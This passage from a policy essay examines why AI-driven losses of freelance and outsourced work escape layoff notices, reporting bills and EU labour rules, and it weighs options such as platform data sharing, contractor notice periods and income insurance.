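But a fall in freelance work would often not be followed by a fall in salaried jobs. Suppose a statistical office follows 60 occupations and issues a warning whenever freelance contracts in one of them fall by a fifth relative to the rest. AI is about to reduce salaried jobs in six of the occupations, and the office correctly warns about five. It also issues warnings for 11 of the other 54, because a platform raised its fees, higher interest rates slowed building work or clients began paying freelancers directly, so only five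 of its 16 warnings are right. The office could use such warnings to decide where to send interviewers, but they would be too unreliable for deciding who gets retraining money.

Nobody knows the real error rate, because generative AI has provided only one episode to learn from. Platform data may also give little advance notice. The payroll evidence is consistent with firms cutting their hiring of young people at about the same time as clients cut their job posts. If that is what happened, platform data would reveal the decline sooner only because the records are available faster, which is still useful when the alternative takes more than a year.

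### Layoff notices

Many protections for workers begin when an employer dismisses employees. In the US, the main example is the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. Employers with at least 100 full-time employees must give 60 days' notice if they close a site with 50 or more jobs, lay off 500 people, or lay off at least 50 who make up a third of a site's full-time staff. New York requires 90 days' notice. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) gives the state's threshold as 25 full-time employees if they make up a third of the site.

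The coffee-machine company would have to give both notices if it dismissed 50 of its 150 employees. It could drop 50 freelancers without giving either, because the federal rules expressly exclude self-employed people from the employees entitled to notice, and New York's rules count full-time employees.

Outsourced staff do count, but as employees of the contractor. Federal rules (eCFR) treat a contractor as part of its client only if it isn't independent, for example because the two have the same owners or the client controls its operations. An ordinary call-centre company therefore has to file its own notice when a client leaves.

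In March 2025 New York's labour department began requiring employers to say on their WARN layoff notices whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and, if so, to name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

AI probably played a part in at least some of those layoffs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts from January to November 2026 for which employers cited AI, 21% of the total (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Yet in a Gallup poll published in June, only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason for their layoff.

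These measures differ partly because employers' reasons for mentioning AI depend on their audience. In a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, which the California committee cites, 59% admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". Mentioning AI can make a company look modern to investors, while reporting it to the state may only attract the attention of a union or a regulator. New York also added the question without changing the law, so employers may think answering is optional, and the form doesn't define automation.

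The reasons employers gave on their New York forms include "contract termination". If a bank replaces an outsourced help desk with AI, the outsourcing company may lay off 200 people and truthfully report that it lost a contract. It may not know what the bank is using instead. An AI checkbox can therefore miss outsourced jobs lost to AI even when the supplier's notice is honest and complete.

Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has required employers that file a federal WARN notice to say whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI or another technological change. The law firm Paul Hastings sets out the wording, which is less ambiguous than New York's. But the requirement only adds a question to the existing notice, so it applies to the same employees as the notice does.

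### How California removed contractors from its bill

California came close to requiring notice for freelancers displaced by AI. As amended in June 2026, Senate Bill 951 would have required employers to give 60 days' notice before AI or other automation displaced 50 or more workers within 30 days. It counted independent contractors as workers if they had provided services to the business for at least six of the previous 12 months. Employers would also have had to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring or contracting for an occupation because of AI.

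The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, objected that contractors were "categorically different from permanent employees" and that California's existing WARN law didn't cover them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that an employer might owe one kind of notice to its employees and another to its contractors for the same cut. It proposed putting the AI rules into the WARN law.

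CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that California legislators narrowed the bill as they revised it. They first moved the layoff notice into the existing law, which covers only employees, and later dropped the duty to report an end to hiring or contracting. The governor signed the result on 30 September. Employers that already have to give notice of a mass layoff must also state how many jobs they are cutting substantially because of automation, which functions they will automate and what kind of technology they will use. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, the thresholds, notice period and penalties are unchanged. Giella says the changes start in July 2027, but the signed text sets no date, and most California laws take effect on 1 January.

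The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), mentions contractors only in a section on a study of how AI affects hiring, which the state's employment department must report to the legislature by 2028. That section defines a "technological cessation in hiring" as a permanent end to "hiring or contracting" for an occupation because of automation. The department may recommend that firms give public notice of such decisions, including how many contractors they affect. It can leave this out, because the law requires it to cover just one or more of four listed subjects.

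Even the June version might not have applied to the 50 freelancers who worked on the manuals. Someone who translates three manuals a year has arguably not provided services for six months, and California probably couldn't count people in Kenya. The duty to report an end to contracting would have fitted the case better, because it didn't depend on how many people lost work or how long each had worked for the firm.

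### Bills that require regular reports

Under other proposals, firms would regularly report figures, whether or not they have announced a layoff. New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act in June 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), the text of the act, covers listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees. Each year they would estimate how many employees they had displaced, hired or given different hours because of AI, and how many vacated positions they had left unfilled for the same reason. The penalty for not reporting is up to $500 a day, which the state can waive if the business complies within 90 days of being notified.

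Supporters, including the AFL-CIO and the Teamsters, were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill at the end of August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto it.

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require similar reports every quarter from listed companies, federal agencies and some large private firms. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced it in November 2025. Three House members introduced their own version in June 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026). Neither bill has become law.

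Both proposals improve on layoff notices because they cover unfilled positions. That matters if firms adjust mainly by hiring less, as the payroll data suggest. But neither requires figures on freelancers or suppliers. The federal bill also counts only people and positions in the United States, so an American bank that closed its own back office in Kraków would not have to report those job cuts.

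Legislators might not need another law to close part of this gap. The New York bill would let the labour department add questions about AI's effects on hiring and on the business, and the federal bill would let the Secretary of Labor ask for other information on AI's job impacts. Both could perhaps use these powers to ask firms what they used to spend on contractors, though companies might challenge such a broad reading.

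Critics doubt that firms can answer the existing questions. In National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026), David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that most AI tools make workers more productive rather than replacing them outright, so it is unclear when AI has contributed to a job cut. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas warns that adding up such answers could lead lawmakers to faulty conclusions. The Business Council of New York State opposes the reports as too intensive in *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*.

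Kertai's objection is strong when applied to the question in these bills. Suppose the coffee-machine company's sales fall by 10%, its writers get faster with AI, and it doesn't replace two who leave. Its managers may not know whether AI caused the reduction in staff. But they could easily report that the company paid 50 freelancers $300,000 last year and nothing this year.

### Consultation and information rights in Europe

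The EU's Collective Redundancies Directive of 1998 requires employers planning large job cuts to consult workers' representatives on ways to avoid or reduce them, and to notify a public authority. The dismissals normally can't take effect until 30 days after that notification. Each country sets the threshold at either 20 dismissals within 90 days or a number within 30 days that rises from ten to 30 with the size of the workplace. The directive covers people who work under the employer's direction, which can include some whose contracts call them self-employed, but not truly independent freelancers.

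Works councils, which represent a firm's employees, sometimes have a right to information about workers who aren't employees. A German employer must tell its works council about people who work in the business without an employment contract, including their tasks and hours. It must also tell the council when it plans to use AI in work processes. But the council negotiates compensation only for employees. If freelancers lose work first, the council may at least get early notice that the employees it represents could be affected.

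Under the EU's AI Act, an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to a high-risk AI system before using it at the workplace. High-risk systems include those that select applicants, allocate tasks or monitor performance. A model that translates manuals isn't one of them, and the people it replaces aren't subject to its decisions, so a company could replace every translator it uses without giving this notice. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027.

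EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. If a platform directs and controls people's work, the law must presume that they are its employees unless the platform proves otherwise. This could bring some platform workers under redundancy rules. It will probably do little for a translator on Upwork who sets her own rates and chooses her clients, and the directive doesn't cover websites that merely let providers advertise to customers. The directive also gives self-employed people some rights, such as an explanation when a platform suspends their account, but that right doesn't apply when a client simply stops ordering work.

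The directive may be more useful for measurement, because it requires the platforms it covers to tell the authorities how many people work through them and on what terms. The binding standards that the International Labour Organisation agreed on in June 2026 could spread similar protections beyond Europe. But they too mostly concern how platforms treat workers, and an ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it.

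### When the client is in another country

The 15 Kenyan freelancers have together lost $90,000 a year because of a decision made in New York. Kenya's government can't require an American company to warn or consult them, and New York's government doesn't have to count them. They could complain to Upwork, but Upwork hasn't broken any rules either.

Labour law normally depends on where people work. The Platform Work Directive, for example, covers work done in the EU wherever the platform is based, so it can protect a freelancer in Leipzig but not one in Nairobi who does the same job for a client in Berlin. Countries that mostly sell freelance work therefore have a political reason to protect freelancers but lack power over the clients, who are mostly in countries that could regulate them but have little political reason to do so.

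Outsourcing is slightly different, because there is a local employer to regulate. If a call-centre company in Manila dismisses agents to install labour-saving technology, Philippine law requires it to give them and the labour department a month's notice and to pay compensation. The authorities would learn about the dismissals, but they might not learn that an American client had ended the contract because of AI.

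Some rules cover moving work abroad but not eliminating it there later. California requires a company to give notice when it moves a call centre abroad. If the company later replaces that call centre with AI, it does not have to notify California officials. The notice of the move may have been their only chance to learn how many people did the work.

### What governments could do

Large buyers could use their existing invoices to report what they spend on freelancers and outsourcing each year, by kind of work and country. Asking only for amounts, not reasons, would avoid Kertai's objection, because researchers could estimate AI's role afterwards by comparing firms and occupations. Firms would have to sort their payments into common categories, which is easy for translation but difficult when a consultancy supplies software, advice and staff for one fee. Many firms would also worry about revealing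 suppliers' prices. A threshold of 50 employees would leave out the café owner and many other platform clients.

The cost to governments need not be high. For an April 2026 version of California's bill, the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951* (2026) cites an estimate of $1.8 million to set up the system and at least $400,000 a year to run it. Those figures exclude businesses' compliance costs, and a system for invoices would be more complicated than one for layoff notices.

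Data from freelance platforms could cover the small clients that company reports would miss. Platforms could send monthly totals to a statistical office and give approved researchers supervised access to individual records. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers access to some data from online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, but none of those platforms is a freelance marketplace. The main risks are to privacy and competition. If only three people in Luxembourg offer legal translation from Finnish, a table of average earnings reveals a good deal about each of them. Platforms would also have to hand over figures that could lower their share price, so a voluntary scheme is likely to stop when its data would be most useful.

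Frazier suggests a third source, partnerships with AI companies, which could show what people use AI for much sooner than an annual report. Such data would show that the coffee-machine company was translating manuals with AI, but without the company's payment records, nobody could tell whether a freelancer, an employee or no one had translated them before.

Notice periods for long-term contractors would help people directly. If the company had to give each of its 50 freelancers 60 days' notice at their usual pay, it would cost about $49,000, or two months of its previous spending on them. The company would still switch to AI, but the freelancers would have time to look for other clients. A client could avoid the rule by changing freelancers every five months, which would hurt the people the rule is supposed to protect.

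In Spain, freelancers who earn at least 75% of their income from one client can register as economically dependent, which entitles them to compensation if that client ends the contract without good cause. A translator who earns $40,000 a year, including $6,000 from the coffee-machine company, gets only 15% of her income from that client. If AI lets all her clients do without her within a year, she can lose almost all her income and get no compensation under this rule, because no single client provided enough of it.

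Income insurance fits her case better because it depends on her total income. Italy has such a scheme for some self-employed people. It pays a few hundred euros a month for six months if their income falls below 70% of its recent average and is low in absolute terms. Claimants don't have to prove that a client dismissed them or that AI was responsible.

Unemployment insurance for freelancers is hard to design. Their income varies anyway, they can work less or delay invoices to qualify, and officials may not know what they earned until they file a tax return. If membership is voluntary, mainly people at high risk of losing work, such as translators, will join, which makes contributions expensive. During the pandemic, the US temporarily paid unemployment benefits to self-employed people. The program showed that a government can pay them quickly, but fraud was extensive, partly because officials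 had few records to check claims against. Better income reporting by platforms would also help officials check claims.

Taxing firms that replace people with AI would be another way to pay for support. State Senator Michelle Hinchey's original New York bill included such a tax, with the revenue meant to offset the effects of displacement. She removed it because her team couldn't say clearly where the money would go. If such a tax applied only when firms dismissed employees, they could also replace freelancers without paying it.

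### Stricter rules for employees only

Governments may make it harder to replace employees. New York legislators have proposed an "automation displacement protection act" that would give employees who lose their jobs to AI a 90-day transition, with continued work, equivalent pay or retraining. A firm that wilfully broke the rules could face penalties of up to $10,000 a day.

In the earlier worked example, a company needed 1.9 years to recover the cost of replacing a $60,000 translator with AI, including $40,000 for her dismissal. Ninety more days of pay would add about $14,800 and lengthen the payback period to 2.4 years, while replacing a freelancer would still pay for itself in four months. This wider gap would give the company even more reason to give its staff the manuals it used to send out for translation.

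Strict labour rules could also create freelance work, since they give firms that are unsure of future demand another reason not to hire employees. Freelancers would then get more work while business was good and lose more when AI improved. Which effect is larger probably varies by occupation, but in either case more of the risk would fall on people without notice periods or unemployment insurance.

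The best argument for protecting employees anyway is that it gives employees, colleges and governments time to adjust. If a firm reduces its staff only as people leave, a 50-year-old translator may keep her job until she retires, and colleges can train fewer new translators. Governments can reform benefits before very large numbers of people need them at once. Freelancers and young people looking for a first job get none of that time. The delay can also end suddenly, as in Bertola's model.

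Whether governments use the time depends on what they know. Anyone with access to the platforms' records could have seen in 2023 that clients were commissioning much less routine translation. That wasn't enough to predict what would happen to staff translators, but it would have been worth telling a student about to start a four-year translation degree.
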